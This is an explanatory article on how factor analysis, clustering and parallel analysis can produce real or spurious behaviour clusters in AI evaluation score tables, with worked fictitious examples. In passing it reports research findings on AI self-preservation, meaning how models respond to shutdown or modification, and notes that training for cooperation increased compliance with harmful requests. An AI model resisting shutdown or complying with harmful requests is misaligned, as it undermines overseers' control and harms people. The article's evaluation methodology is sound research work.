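# Real and spurious behaviour clusters in AI evaluation scores

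## What an evaluation battery, a factor and a cluster are

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. One evaluation might consist of arithmetic problems with known answers, and another of requests for help with a crime, where the tester records whether the model refuses. A battery is a set of tests that researchers give to every model in a group. The results form a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per test. Researchers often then look for tests whose scores rise and fall together across the models, and propose that something in the models causes the pattern.

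Psychologists have done this with people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and proposed a general mental ability, *g*, to explain it. Researchers now apply the same methods to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but their findings differ. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, reported three separate abilities in 29 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports only one, based on 156 models and 10 widely used tests. Other studies look at conduct rather than skill. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, such as honesty and resistance to manipulation, and reported one general factor of "alignment", meaning roughly that a model behaves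 as people want it to.

Grouping behaviours is appealing because nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet. If the behaviours in a group are really related, an evaluator can test a few and infer the rest. Petrova and Burden suggest that a general alignment score "might also predict performance on novel, untested behaviours". If the group isn't real, the evaluator has no basis for that inference and may be wrongly reassured about behaviour that nobody has checked.

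### From scores to a group of tests

Take six models, A to F, and five tests with marks out of 100. The scores are fictitious.

| Model | Arithmetic | Coding | Refusal | Honesty | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 31 | 82 | 79 | 54 |
| B | 48 | 25 | 70 | 55 | 38 |
| C | 56 | 37 | 90 | 85 | 70 |
| D | 64 | 43 | 78 | 61 | 30 |
| E | 72 | 55 | 74 | 67 | 46 |
| F | 80 | 49 | 86 | 73 | 62 |

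The columns have different averages and spreads, so the analyst first standardises them by subtracting the column's mean from each score and dividing by the column's standard deviation. Arithmetic has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 13.66, so model A's 40 becomes −1.46. On coding, A's 31 becomes −0.88. The correlation between two columns is the average product of their standardised scores. For arithmetic and coding, the six products are 1.29, 1.29, 0.09, 0.09, 1.29 and 1.29, and their average is 0.89, close to the maximum of 1. Repeating this calculation for every pair of columns gives the correlation matrix, R.

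| | Arithmetic | Coding | Refusal | Honesty | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | | | | |
| Coding | 0.89 | 1 | | | |
| Refusal | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1 | | |
| Honesty | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 1 | |
| Privacy | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 1 |

Arithmetic and coding scores correlate with each other, as do refusal, honesty and privacy scores, but there is almost no correlation between the two groups. A reader can find the groups by eye in a table this small, but 37 columns give 666 correlations, so researchers need a procedure.

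Principal component analysis is the simplest method. A principal component is a weighted sum of the scores. The first component uses the weights that make this sum vary as much as possible from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise the sum could grow without limit. The second component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible, and so on. The variance of each component is its eigenvalue. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues of five tests add up to 5. Here the first two are 2.77 and 1.86, and the other three total 0.37, so the first two components capture 93% of the variance. A test's loading on a component is its correlation with that component. The three conduct tests load at about 0.94 on the first component, compared with 0.21 for arithmetic and 0.27 for coding. On the second component, arithmetic loads at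 0.95 and coding at 0.93.

A large first eigenvalue mostly reflects the fact that scores tend to rise together. If *p* standardised test scores are given equal weights whose squares sum to 1, the variance of the weighted sum is 1 + (*p* − 1) × *r̄*, where *r̄* is the average correlation between tests. The first eigenvalue is the variance under the optimal weights, so it can't be smaller. Petrova and Burden report an average correlation of 0.54 among their 37 behaviours, which implies a first eigenvalue of at least 20.4, or 55% of the variance. They found 22.28, or 60%. That figure doesn't show what causes the scores to rise together.

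### The common factor model

Principal components carry no claim about causes. Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, treats them as pure algebra, a way to summarise data by its directions of greatest variance. Factor analysis starts from a hypothesis instead: a few unobserved variables, the factors, produce the correlations. For a single AI model the hypothesis reads

x = Λf + e

Here x is the list of the model's standardised scores, f is its position on each factor, and Λ (lambda) is the table of loadings, with a row per test and a column per factor. The last term, e, is whatever part of each score belongs to one test alone. If the parts in e are unrelated to one another and to the factors, and the factors are unrelated to each other and have a variance of 1, it follows that

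R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

where Λᵀ is Λ with rows and columns exchanged and Ψ (psi) holds the variances of e. Ψ is zero everywhere except on its diagonal. That is the whole content of the hypothesis: Ψ can add to a test's own variance but never to the correlation between two tests, so the factors have to account for every correlation in the table. With one factor, the correlation between two tests is just the product of their loadings.

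For example, the correlations among the three conduct tests are 0.89 (refusal and honesty), 0.83 (refusal and privacy) and 0.89 (honesty and privacy). Multiplying the two that involve honesty and dividing by the third gives 0.95, the square of honesty's loading, so the loading is 0.97. The same calculation gives loadings of 0.91 for refusal and privacy. A test's squared loading, called its communality, is the share of its variance that the factor accounts for. This is 95% for honesty and 83% for each of the other two. The remaining 5% and 17% go into Ψ.

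The loadings reproduce the three correlations exactly, but this is no evidence for the factor, because three loadings can nearly always match three positive correlations. The one-factor hypothesis can fail only once a fourth test is added, because four loadings then have to match six correlations.

Principal component analysis of the same three tests gives loadings of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.95. The difference looks small, but the product of the loadings for refusal and privacy is now 0.90, while the actual correlation is 0.83. The component overshoots because it has to account for all the variance of each test, including the part that no other test shares. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that, as a model of common causes, principal component analysis is the factor model with e set to zero. This is a poor assumption for AI tests, because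 a test may demand its answers in an odd format or phrase its instructions in a way that trips up some models, and those quirks then affect what the analyst takes for a general ability.

Adachi (2022), in *Factor Analysis Procedures Revisited from the Comprehensive Model*, splits the unshared part into a specific factor, which belongs to one test, and error. The usual form of factor analysis estimates only their sum. In an AI evaluation, the effect of an odd answer format would belong to the specific factor and recur on every run, while the randomness in a model's replies would be error and vary between runs, so running the test again can separate the two.

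The choice of method can alter the conclusion. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers eight safety tests and 134 models, applied a standard rule for choosing the number of factors. The rule retained three factors when it was matched to factor analysis and two when it was based on principal components. With two or more factors, infinitely many versions of Λ reproduce R equally well, so the analyst must also choose among them, a step called rotation. Preacher and MacCallum, in *Repairing Tom Swift’s Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, warn that poor decisions about the method, the number of factors and the rotation can have "drastic consequences" for the result.

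The analyst's freedom also depends on the kind of factor analysis. In exploratory analysis, every loading in Λ is free, and the analyst uses the data to determine which tests go with which factor. In confirmatory analysis, the researcher fixes some loadings at zero beforehand. For the fictitious battery, this might mean that arithmetic and coding have no loading on the conduct factor. Those zeros are predictions that can be wrong. Ilić and Gignac (2024), as Kearns recounts, tried to sort a battery of AI tests by a theory of human abilities, could not get an acceptable fit, and settled on a different two-factor arrangement. An analyst who revises the predictions after seeing the data is doing exploratory analysis again, even if the software labels the analysis confirmatory, and needs new data to test the revised predictions fairly.

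### Grouping tests and grouping models

The groups so far have been of columns, but an algorithm can also group the rows, and "cluster" is used for both. In the k-means method, for instance, the analyst chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm divides the rows so that each lies as near as possible to the average of its own group. With two groups, k-means splits the six fictitious models into A, C and F, which are above average on all three conduct tests, and B, D and E, which are below average on all three.

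When tests form a group, a model's behaviour on one is evidence about its behaviour on the others, so a model that refuses harmful requests probably also protects privacy. Grouping models supports inferences between systems. If F resembles C, what testers learned about C may hold for F. Evidence for one kind of group is not evidence for the other. The conduct tests would still correlate if the six models ranged from worst-behaved to best with no gaps, and k-means would still return two groups because the analyst set the number of groups to two.

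### Three ways a grouping can mislead

A grouping may come from sampling noise, in which case it would not show up in a fresh sample. Among only six models, two unrelated tests will show a correlation stronger than 0.81, positive or negative, about one time in twenty, and five tests make ten pairs. Researchers can check for noise by repeating the identical analysis on a new set of models or on null data, such as the same table with each column shuffled separately at random, which breaks every link between tests. If shuffled tables often yield a first eigenvalue as large as 2.77, that value in the real table is little evidence of a real grouping. An eigenvalue larger than those from shuffled tables rules out noise but doesn't show where the correlation comes from.

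A grouping can also recur every time and still be an artefact of how the researchers produced the scores or chose the models. Many behaviour tests rely on a judge, a language model that scores other models' answers. If one judge marks all three conduct tests and gives higher scores to a polite, hedged style, polite models gain on all three, and the tests correlate even if the conduct they are meant to measure does not. Testing more models with the same judge will repeat the error. Researchers can check for it by changing the suspect part of the method, for example by using another judge, human raters or a different answer format. Lineage, the descent of several models from a common base model, developer or training data, can have the same effect, since ten closely related models that behave alike are not ten independent observations. In that case, researchers can keep one model per family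 and see whether the grouping holds.

A factor can partly reflect differences in model size. The models in Burnell and colleagues' sample ranged from 0.41 billion to 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of size. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. Size does improve scores, so this isn't a measurement error. But the factor's strength depends on the range of sizes in the sample, and comparing models of similar size would show how much of the factor remains.

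Finally, a correlation may be real without having a single cause. If a careful developer trains its models separately for refusal, honesty and privacy, and a careless one does none of this, the three scores will rise and fall together across the two developers' models. The correlation will persist with a new judge and with next year's models, even though nothing inside any one model connects the three behaviours. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their own general factor could reflect developers who apply similar training across objectives. Factor analysis cannot distinguish one shared cause from several coinciding causes, because both can produce the same R.

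An experiment can get further by changing one behaviour and measuring the others. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, did this for 24 traits in three models, raising one trait at a time through instructions, examples or further training. The other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the target, and not always in the direction that a single factor of good conduct would imply. For example, training for cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests.

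### What the difference means for an evaluator

Suppose a seventh model is tested only on refusal and scores one standard deviation above average. Given the correlation of 0.83, the best forecast for its privacy score is 0.83 standard deviations above average, give or take 0.56. If the grouping was chance, the refusal score doesn't help predict privacy. If it was an artefact of the judge, the privacy score may well match the forecast because the judge's scoring favours the same style again, but users' data are no safer. If several causes merely coincided, the forecast is reliable for models developed in the same way as the first six, but not for one whose developer worked on refusal alone. Researchers can test the forecast directly with a held-out task, which they leave out when looking for the grouping and use afterwards to check it, though this tests the forecast only for models like those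 in the sample.

Even a strong general factor can fail to predict the behaviour that matters most. In the battery that Petrova and Burden used, 36 of the 37 behaviours loaded positively on the general factor. The exception was self-preservation, which is how a model responds to the prospect of shutdown or modification. It had a loading of −0.11, so the general factor accounted for about 1% of the variation between models on that behaviour. An evaluator who tested only the other 36 behaviours could have done little better than guess how a model would score on self-preservation.

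## Mathematics and simulation: how groups appear in noise

The correlation between two unrelated tests approaches zero as more models are tested, but with only two dozen models it is typically 0.1 or 0.2 away from zero, and sometimes much more. With 24 models, a correlation stronger than 0.40 in either direction passes the customary threshold of p = 0.05, which means that two unrelated tests would produce one that strong only 5% of the time. That is a reasonable safeguard for a single pair, but a battery of 37 behaviours, the size that Petrova and Burden used, has 666 pairs. Even if all the behaviours are unrelated, about 33 pairs will pass the threshold, and the strongest correlation will usually exceed 0.6.

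Chance correlations also tend to form clusters. Suppose honesty scores happen to correlate at 0.6 with both refusal and privacy scores in some sample. Refusal and privacy scores will then correlate with each other at 0.36 on average (0.6 × 0.6), because both happen to vary with honesty across these particular models. So a table of pure noise contains small sets of tests that seem to belong together, and principal component analysis will detect them.

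### The largest eigenvalue in pure noise

If we could test an unlimited number of models, the correlations between unrelated tests would be exactly zero and every eigenvalue would equal 1, because no weighted sum of scores would vary more than any other. In a finite sample, some sums vary more than others by chance, and we can calculate how much more.

Take *p* unrelated tests and *n* models. If the analyst fixes the weights before seeing any scores, the weighted sum has a variance of about 1. Its *n* values, squared and added up, come to about *n*, and the square root of that total is √*n*. Choosing the *p* weights to suit the sample can add roughly another √*p*. Squaring √*n* + √*p* and dividing by *n* turns this back into a variance:

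largest noise eigenvalue ≈ (1 + √(*p*/*n*))²

This argument is rough, but the result is exact in the limit of large tables. It is the upper edge of the distribution of noise eigenvalues that the mathematicians Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur derived in 1967. The lower edge is (1 − √(*p*/*n*))².

Burnell and colleagues had 27 tests and 29 models, so *p*/*n* is 0.93, its square root is 0.965, and the upper edge is 1.965², or about 3.9. A first component with that eigenvalue would capture 14% of the variance of the 27 tests, but noise alone could produce it. The table below gives the same calculation for other sizes, along with the expected number of eigenvalues above 1 and the variance those components capture together.

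| Tests | Models or people | Upper edge | Share of variance | Eigenvalues above 1 | Their combined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 2.66 | 13% | 8.6 | 70% |
| 27 | 29 | 3.86 | 14% | 10.7 | 79% |
| 37 | 24 | 5.02 | 14% | 13.4 | 87% |
| 27 | 675 | 1.44 | 5% | 12.9 | 56% |

The formula is for very large tables, and as *Sequential detection of low-rank changes using extreme eigenvalues* (2017) notes, it doesn't describe how the largest eigenvalue varies from sample to sample. The Tracy–Widom law describes that variation. *On the largest eigenvalue of Wishart matrices with identity covariance* (El Karoui, 2008) reports numerical experiments in which the law was a reasonable approximation even when one side of the table was small. For 27 tests and 29 models, the law gives an average largest eigenvalue of about 3.5, with one sample in twenty above about 4.1. The scores needn't follow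 a bell curve. *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion* (Braeken and van Assen, 2017) reports that the theoretical distributions also fit other kinds of data well, including small data sets.

The formula can also support a finding. Petrova and Burden's first eigenvalue was 22.28, while noise in a table of that size would give about 5, so sampling noise doesn't explain their general factor. Later components are much more likely to reflect noise, because their eigenvalues are smaller and an analyst has to decide how many to keep.

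### Kaiser's rule and the scree plot

The most popular stopping rule, which the psychologist Henry Kaiser proposed in 1960, is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a component should capture more variance than a single test does. The rule also had support from Louis Guttman's 1954 proof that, where the factor model holds exactly, the number of eigenvalues above 1 is a lower bound on the number of factors.

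Preacher and MacCallum point out that Guttman's proof is about the population, meaning the correlations that an unlimited sample would show, but researchers apply Kaiser's rule to samples. The eigenvalues of standardised tests average exactly 1, so unless they all equal 1, some must be higher. An analyst who follows the rule will therefore find factors in any sample of noise. With 27 tests and 29 models, they would find ten or eleven factors, capturing about four-fifths of the variance. More data doesn't solve this, because even with 675 models, or 25 for each test, nearly half the noise eigenvalues exceed 1, though none by much.

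Keeping too many factors, or over-extraction, also happens when some of the structure is real. Braeken and van Assen simulated two unrelated factors, each measured by four tests, with samples of 100. When the loadings were 0.8, the first three eigenvalues averaged 3.18, 2.67 and 0.51, and Kaiser's rule would normally keep the correct two factors. When the loadings were 0.4, they averaged 1.71, 1.42 and 1.10, so the analyst would often keep a third factor that didn't exist.

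The rule can also find too few factors. Braeken and van Assen's formulas imply that if two factors have four equally good tests each and correlate above 0.75, the second eigenvalue is below 1 even in the population. An analyst using the rule would then merge two real factors into one. This could easily matter for AI capabilities, which tend to correlate strongly.

Many analysts use a scree plot instead. They plot the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and keep those before the last large drop. Several studies that Preacher and MacCallum cite found this accurate most of the time. But eigenvalues from noise also slope downwards, and they can include a large drop. Johnstone, in *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices*, lists the eigenvalues from a typical sample of ten observations on ten unrelated variables. The largest four are 3.07, 1.40, 1.12 and 0.78, and the smallest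 is 0.003. The correct number of components to keep is zero, but an analyst using the scree plot might well keep one, because of the fall from 3.07 to 1.40, and one using Kaiser's rule would keep three. The standard remedy is parallel analysis, which replaces the fixed threshold of 1 with eigenvalues from random data.

### Rotation

Settling the number of factors still doesn't settle the loadings. Let T be a rotation, a table of numbers that turns the factor axes while keeping them at right angles. For any such table, TTᵀ is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere). Replacing Λ with ΛT then gives

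(ΛT)(ΛT)ᵀ = ΛTTᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

The implied correlations are the same for every T. A fictitious example with four tests shows how much can depend on the choice of rotation.

| Test | Factor 1, before | Factor 2, before | Factor 1, after | Factor 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Coding | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.78 | −0.07 |
| Refusal | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Honesty | 0.50 | −0.60 | −0.07 | 0.78 |

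Before rotation, all four tests load on the first factor, and an analyst might report a general factor of model quality, plus a second factor that separates skill from conduct. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees replaces them with one factor for skill and another for conduct. Both versions imply the same correlation for every pair of tests, including 0.60 between arithmetic and coding and 0.11 between arithmetic and refusal. An analyst therefore couldn't determine which version is right by collecting more scores on these four tests.

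Researchers normally choose the version that is easiest to read. Louis Thurstone, who developed much of factor analysis in the 1930s and 1940s, recommended what he called simple structure, where each factor has high loadings on its own set of tests and low loadings elsewhere. Varimax, which Kaiser published in 1958, finds such a version automatically by maximising the variance of the squared loadings within each column. This pushes every loading towards either zero or a large value. In the example, it would produce the right-hand version. Varimax keeps the factors uncorrelated, while oblique rotation lets them correlate.

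A tidy table after rotation is weak evidence of structure in the scores, because rotation produces the tidiest table it can whether or not there is any. With ten noise factors there are 45 separate angles to adjust, and each adjustment can remove some of the clutter from the table. The result is a set of short lists of tests, each of which a researcher could then name.

### Nine factors from a book of random numbers

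In *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis*, Armstrong and Soelberg (1968) analysed random numbers presented as 50 employees' ratings of their supervisors on 20 traits. They ran a principal component analysis, kept the components with eigenvalues above 1 and rotated them. The resulting nine factors captured 71% of the variance. One, named "social leadership", had loadings of 0.72 for warm, 0.71 for active, 0.64 for enthusiastic and 0.55 for ambitious. Another, named "fascism", combined low scores for sensitive and democratic with a high score for responsible. They found it easy to name all nine factors and to recall published studies that seemed to support them.

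The employees were fictional, and their ratings came from a book of random numbers that the Rand Corporation published in 1955. Armstrong and Soelberg attached the trait names to the columns before the analysis and ran it only once, so they hadn't searched for a good result.

The experiment is limited evidence because it used a single random draw, and only two authors with a point to make judged how easily the factors could be named. The number of factors, however, was typical of random data. For 20 tests and 50 people, the Marchenko–Pastur distribution gives 8.6 eigenvalues above 1, accounting for 70% of the variance, which is almost exactly what the experiment found. The experiment also had 2.5 people per test, whereas Burnell and colleagues had about one model per test, and Petrova and Burden had fewer models than behaviours. Noise can therefore produce larger spurious factors in those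 tables than in this one.

Factors found in noise are easy to name because the variables' labels have meanings of their own. "Warm", "active", "enthusiastic" and "ambitious" describe a recognisable sort of person even if chance grouped them. If Armstrong and Soelberg had assigned the 20 labels to their variables in a different order, the same nine factors would have received different names, probably just as good. The analyst can also adjust a name to fit an awkward loading. If honesty and refusal load positively on a chance factor and humour loads negatively, the factor could be "caution". If humour loads positively, it could be "good character". An imaginative analyst could name most combinations, so finding a name for a factor is hardly a test of it. Predicting in advance which tests will load together is a much harder test.

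The way researchers present loadings helps make spurious factors look convincing. Armstrong and Soelberg followed common practice and printed only the 20 loadings, out of 180, that were stronger than 0.5. Readers of that table see short, clean lists without the middling loadings that would make the groups look less distinct.

They also surveyed 46 published factor analyses from six journals. Thirty gave no measure of whether the factors were reliable, and 21 gave no evidence of reliability or validity. They thought some of the results were no more impressive than those from their own random numbers.

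### Tom Swift's metal boxes

A year earlier, Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, had asked instead whether factor analysis would recover a structure that was really there. In his example, a fictional analyst, Tom Swift, receives 63 solid metal boxes, seven in each of nine metals, and takes 11 measurements of each box. The five basic measurements are thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. The other six, such as volume, weight and surface area, are calculated from these.

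Swift keeps components with eigenvalues above 1, rotates them so that they stay uncorrelated and interprets loadings above 0.7. He gets three factors, which capture 90.7% of the variance, and calls them compactness, intensity and shortness. The five basic dimensions do not appear among them. When he keeps a fourth factor, three of the four resemble thickness, length and width, but density and cost per pound still share a factor. When he adds nine more properties, such as hardness and boiling point, he gets five factors, which he calls impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length.

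Armstrong concluded that an analyst with no prior theory cannot judge the result. The four-factor version looks sensible only to someone who already knows about boxes. He also noted that volume and surface area correlated at 0.969 in these data, so Swift might mistakenly treat them as one property. The correlation held only for the boxes in the shipment, since a very thin box can have the same surface area as a cube but a far smaller volume.

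Preacher and MacCallum replied in 2003 that Armstrong had shown the effects of bad choices and then blamed the method. They listed six faults. Swift used principal components where he wanted underlying causes, relied on Kaiser's rule, forced the factors to be uncorrelated and ignored loadings below an arbitrary cut-off. He also had only one separate measurement for cost per pound, one of the basic dimensions, and included measurements such as volume that don't depend linearly on those dimensions. The combination of principal components, Kaiser's rule and varimax was common enough to be nicknamed "Little Jiffy".

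The ban on correlated factors did particular harm. Armstrong had generated his boxes at random, with width at least as great as thickness and length at least as great as width. Preacher and MacCallum simulated 10,000 boxes the same way and found that the three dimensions correlated at 0.60, 0.37 and 0.22. They then reanalysed a reconstruction of Swift's correlations, using factor analysis with an oblique rotation. Kaiser's rule again gave three factors, but the scree plot and parallel analysis both gave four. These were thickness, width, length, and a factor combining density with cost per pound, which Preacher and MacCallum thought reasonable because few measurements related to either.

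They also showed Kaiser's rule making the opposite error, keeping too many factors, on real data from 24 mental tests that 145 Illinois schoolchildren took in the 1930s. The rule kept five factors because five eigenvalues exceeded 1, the fifth by only 0.014. The scree plot and parallel analysis gave four, which matched the verbal, numerical, spatial and memory abilities that earlier researchers had reported.

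Preacher and MacCallum's reply answers Armstrong's stronger claim, because careful choices recovered most of a known structure that careless ones had hidden. It is less effective against his point about theory. They rejected a fifth factor partly because it didn't make the solution easier to interpret, and they made that judgement knowing what the boxes were. Their corrections also don't address the random-number experiment, where a better rotation would only have made Armstrong and Soelberg's noise look more orderly. The box data had exact measurements and strong relationships, whereas AI score tables with about as many tests as models are in some respects closer to the random numbers.

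### Default choices and the room they leave

Fabrigar, Wegener and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluating the Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis in Psychological Research*, reviewed each decision in a factor analysis, reanalysed three published data sets and surveyed articles from 1991 to 1995 in two leading journals. East Carolina University's *Review of Article on Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis* summarises their advice: include at least three or four tests for each expected factor, use factor analysis rather than principal components to find underlying causes, distrust both Kaiser's rule and the scree plot, and prefer oblique rotation. About half of the surveyed articles used principal components to look for underlying causes, and most of those that explained how they chose the number of factors cited Kaiser's rule. The East Carolina reviewer suspects that this was because SPSS, a popular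 statistics program, had these settings as its defaults. Kellow (2005), in *Exploratory Factor Analysis in Two Measurement Journals*, found many authors still using principal components with Kaiser's rule.

When Fabrigar and colleagues reanalysed other researchers' data with an oblique rotation instead of varimax, the pattern of loadings was almost always the same. They were more worried about the number of factors, and preferred keeping too many to keeping too few. Keeping too many still recovers the main factors well and adds a few poorly defined ones, whereas keeping too few distorts the main factors. This advice is sound if the data contain main factors, but in a table of noise all the factors are poorly defined extras.

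They also hold that a solution nobody can interpret has little value. It seems right to reject a solution for that reason, but being interpretable is a poor reason to accept one, because a solution from Armstrong and Soelberg's random numbers would have passed the same test.

An analyst who can choose between two extraction methods, three ways of setting the number of factors, two rotations and three cut-offs for a "high" loading can analyse a single table in 36 defensible ways. If each analysis had a 5% chance of turning noise into something publishable, and the 36 were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 84%. They share the same data, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. This can happen without dishonesty. Trying a second rotation because the first was hard to interpret is normal practice, and stopping when the factors make sense is enough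 to bias the results towards ones that are easy to interpret. Armstrong recommended that researchers write down the expected number of factors, and which tests should go together, before they look at the data. Few of the studies that he and Soelberg surveyed had tried to do so, and some didn't report enough about their choices for others to repeat the analysis.

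## Comparing factors with random data

*A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis* (Horn, 1965) introduced parallel analysis to correct Kaiser's rule. Horn generated random tables with as many rows and columns as the real one, and kept a component only if its eigenvalue was larger than the matching eigenvalue from the random tables. The method guards well against chance groupings, but it tests a narrower claim than its users sometimes think and can miss real factors when one factor dominates.

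### The procedure

An analyst would normally take these steps:

1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real correlation matrix and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. Generate a table of the same size in which the tests are unrelated, and sort its eigenvalues too.
3. Repeat step 2 between 100 and 1,000 times. For each rank (largest, second largest and so on), find the 95th percentile, the value that only 5% of the random tables exceed.
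4. Compare the real eigenvalues with these thresholds in order. Keep components until one fails, then stop.

*Re-evaluation of the psychometric properties of ATE following changes in euthanasia regulations* gives the numbers for a real case, a Spanish questionnaire with ten variables and 778 respondents.

| Component | Real eigenvalue | 95th percentile in random data | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
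| 1 | 5.139 | 1.229 | Keep |
| 2 | 1.179 | 1.163 | Keep |
| 3 | 0.872 | 1.116 | Stop |

The second component passed by only 0.016. Its eigenvalue would vary by several hundredths between samples of this size, so another 778 people could easily have produced a different result. *Improving the Use of Parallel Analysis by Accounting for Sampling Variability* argues that analysts should allow for variation in the real eigenvalues as well as the random ones.

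Horn used the average random eigenvalue as his threshold. In pure noise, the first eigenvalue exceeds its average nearly half the time, so later researchers used the 95th percentile instead. The stricter threshold helps less when there are real factors to find, because it also misses more of them. Lim and Jahng (2019), in *Determining the Number of Factors Using Parallel Analysis and Its Recent Variants*, simulated data with known numbers of factors. With one factor, the 95th percentile gave the right number 94% of the time and the average 89%. With two or more, the 95th percentile was right 63% of the time and the average 65%.

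### Simulated or shuffled scores

The random tables can come from a random number generator, usually one that produces scores following a bell curve. Alternatively, the analyst can shuffle each column of the real table separately, which keeps each test's set of scores. Buja and Eyuboglu published this version in 1992.

Shuffling the real scores is safer than drawing random numbers from a bell curve when the scores are lopsided, such as when most models get nearly full marks on a test and a few do very badly. If two such tests each have one extreme score, and both scores happen to belong to the same model, the tests will correlate strongly. Numbers drawn from a bell curve are seldom that extreme, so using them can understate how large an eigenvalue can arise by chance.

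The number of shuffles can be small. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) describes a version with 19 shuffles that keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding eigenvalue from every shuffle. If the tests are unrelated, the real table is one of 20 equally random tables, so its first eigenvalue has a one in twenty chance of being the largest. The paper also proposes calculating the threshold from the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which is faster and gives the same answer every time.

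For decades, the case for parallel analysis rested on simulations. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proved that the shuffling version finds sufficiently large factors under certain conditions, including that the table has many tests and that each factor affects more than a few of them. Batteries with eight or ten tests are far from meeting the first of these conditions.

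### Components or common factors

The procedure above uses principal components, so the correlation matrix has ones on its diagonal. In the common-factor version, the analyst first replaces each 1 with an estimate of the test's communality, usually the share of its variance that the other tests predict. This removes most of the unshared variance. It also greatly lowers the thresholds, because tests in random data share almost no variance.

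The rule can then keep very small factors. *Development and preliminary psychometric evaluation of a modified Chinese instrument*, a paper on a questionnaire about exercise and diabetes, lists eigenvalues of 10.783, 0.593, 0.405 and 0.162 against thresholds of 0.569, 0.354, 0.289 and 0.239. The rule keeps three factors, although the first eigenvalue is 18 times the second.

Whether that is a mistake depends partly on what should count as a factor. In half of their simulations, Lim and Jahng added minor factors, which weakly influence many variables and which a researcher wouldn't want to count. When there were two or more main factors and no minor ones, the common-factor version was right 78% of the time and the component version 66%. Adding minor factors lowered these rates to 23% and 60%. AI batteries probably contain many minor factors, since two benchmarks may share a topic, a question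 format or a few sources.

### What the test rejects

The tests are independent in every random table, whether simulated or shuffled. So when the first eigenvalue passes, the analyst can reject the hypothesis that all the tests are independent. That hypothesis is easy to reject for AI models, and few people would have expected it to hold, because larger and newer models tend to do better on most tests of skill. Passing doesn't show that the tests have a single cause, or that the cause lies in the models.

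Comparing factors with shuffled data can't distinguish an artefact from a real cluster, because shuffling removes the correlations created by the artefact along with all the others. Suppose ten conduct tests measure unrelated behaviours, but one judge marks them all, and its preference for polite answers accounts for 20% of the variance in each set of scores. Every pair of tests will correlate at 0.2, which gives a first eigenvalue of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. With 100 models, the first eigenvalue of the shuffled data reaches only about 1.7, so the judge's preference is counted as a factor. With 1,000 models, it reaches only about 1.2, so the false factor passes by a wider margin.

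Lineage also makes the threshold too low. For example, 134 models might belong to 27 families, each with about five near-identical members. Their scores on eight unrelated tests would hold about as much independent information as scores from 27 unrelated models, where noise can produce an eigenvalue of about 2.4. But shuffling each column separately breaks up the families, so the shuffled tables behave like tables of 134 unrelated models, where noise produces eigenvalues of only up to about 1.5. An eigenvalue of 2 that arose by chance would therefore pass the threshold.

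### How a large first factor hides later ones

Parallel analysis can also keep too few factors. For example, 100 models might take ten tests, five of skill and five of conduct, where each test loads at 0.8 on its own factor and the two factors correlate at 0.7. In the population, the first eigenvalue is 5.80, the second is 1.32 and the other eight are 0.36 each. In random tables of this size, the 95th percentile for the second eigenvalue is about 1.5, so parallel analysis will usually keep only one of the two factors.

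The threshold is too high because the eigenvalues of ten standardised tests always add up to 10. In a random table, the first is roughly 1.5, which leaves 8.5 for the other nine. In this real table, the first is 5.8, which leaves only 4.2, yet the second has to pass the same threshold. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* (Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper, 2021) explains that random data without factors are therefore the right comparison for the first eigenvalue only. For the same reason, the failure of the third component in the Spanish questionnaire is poor evidence that it was noise.

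Revised parallel analysis uses new comparison data for each factor it tests. As *Type I and Type II Error Rates and Overall Accuracy* (Green, Thompson and colleagues, 2014) describes it, the *k*th real eigenvalue must exceed the *k*th eigenvalue in data simulated with *k* − 1 factors. To test for a second factor, the analyst fits a one-factor model to the real scores, simulates many tables from its loadings and records their second eigenvalues. In the example, this lowers the threshold from about 1.5 to about 0.8, and the second real eigenvalue is well above it.

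Another remedy is Ruscio and Roche's comparison-data method, described in *The comparison data forest*. It also simulates tables with known numbers of factors, but reproduces each test's own distribution of scores. Dobriban and Owen instead estimate the first factor's contribution, subtract it and look for further factors in what remains. They use the term "shadowing" for the problem of a strong factor hiding weaker ones. One of their examples is the large factor for overall ability in educational testing, which is close to the situation with AI benchmarks. In simulations for *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020), shadowing occurred only when the stronger signal was more than four times as strong as the weaker one. According to *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026), shadowing still affects the improved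 methods, including Dobriban and Owen's.

The revised version has the better logic, but that hasn't made it more accurate overall. Lim and Jahng's results for continuous scores and two or more factors, all using the 95th percentile, were:

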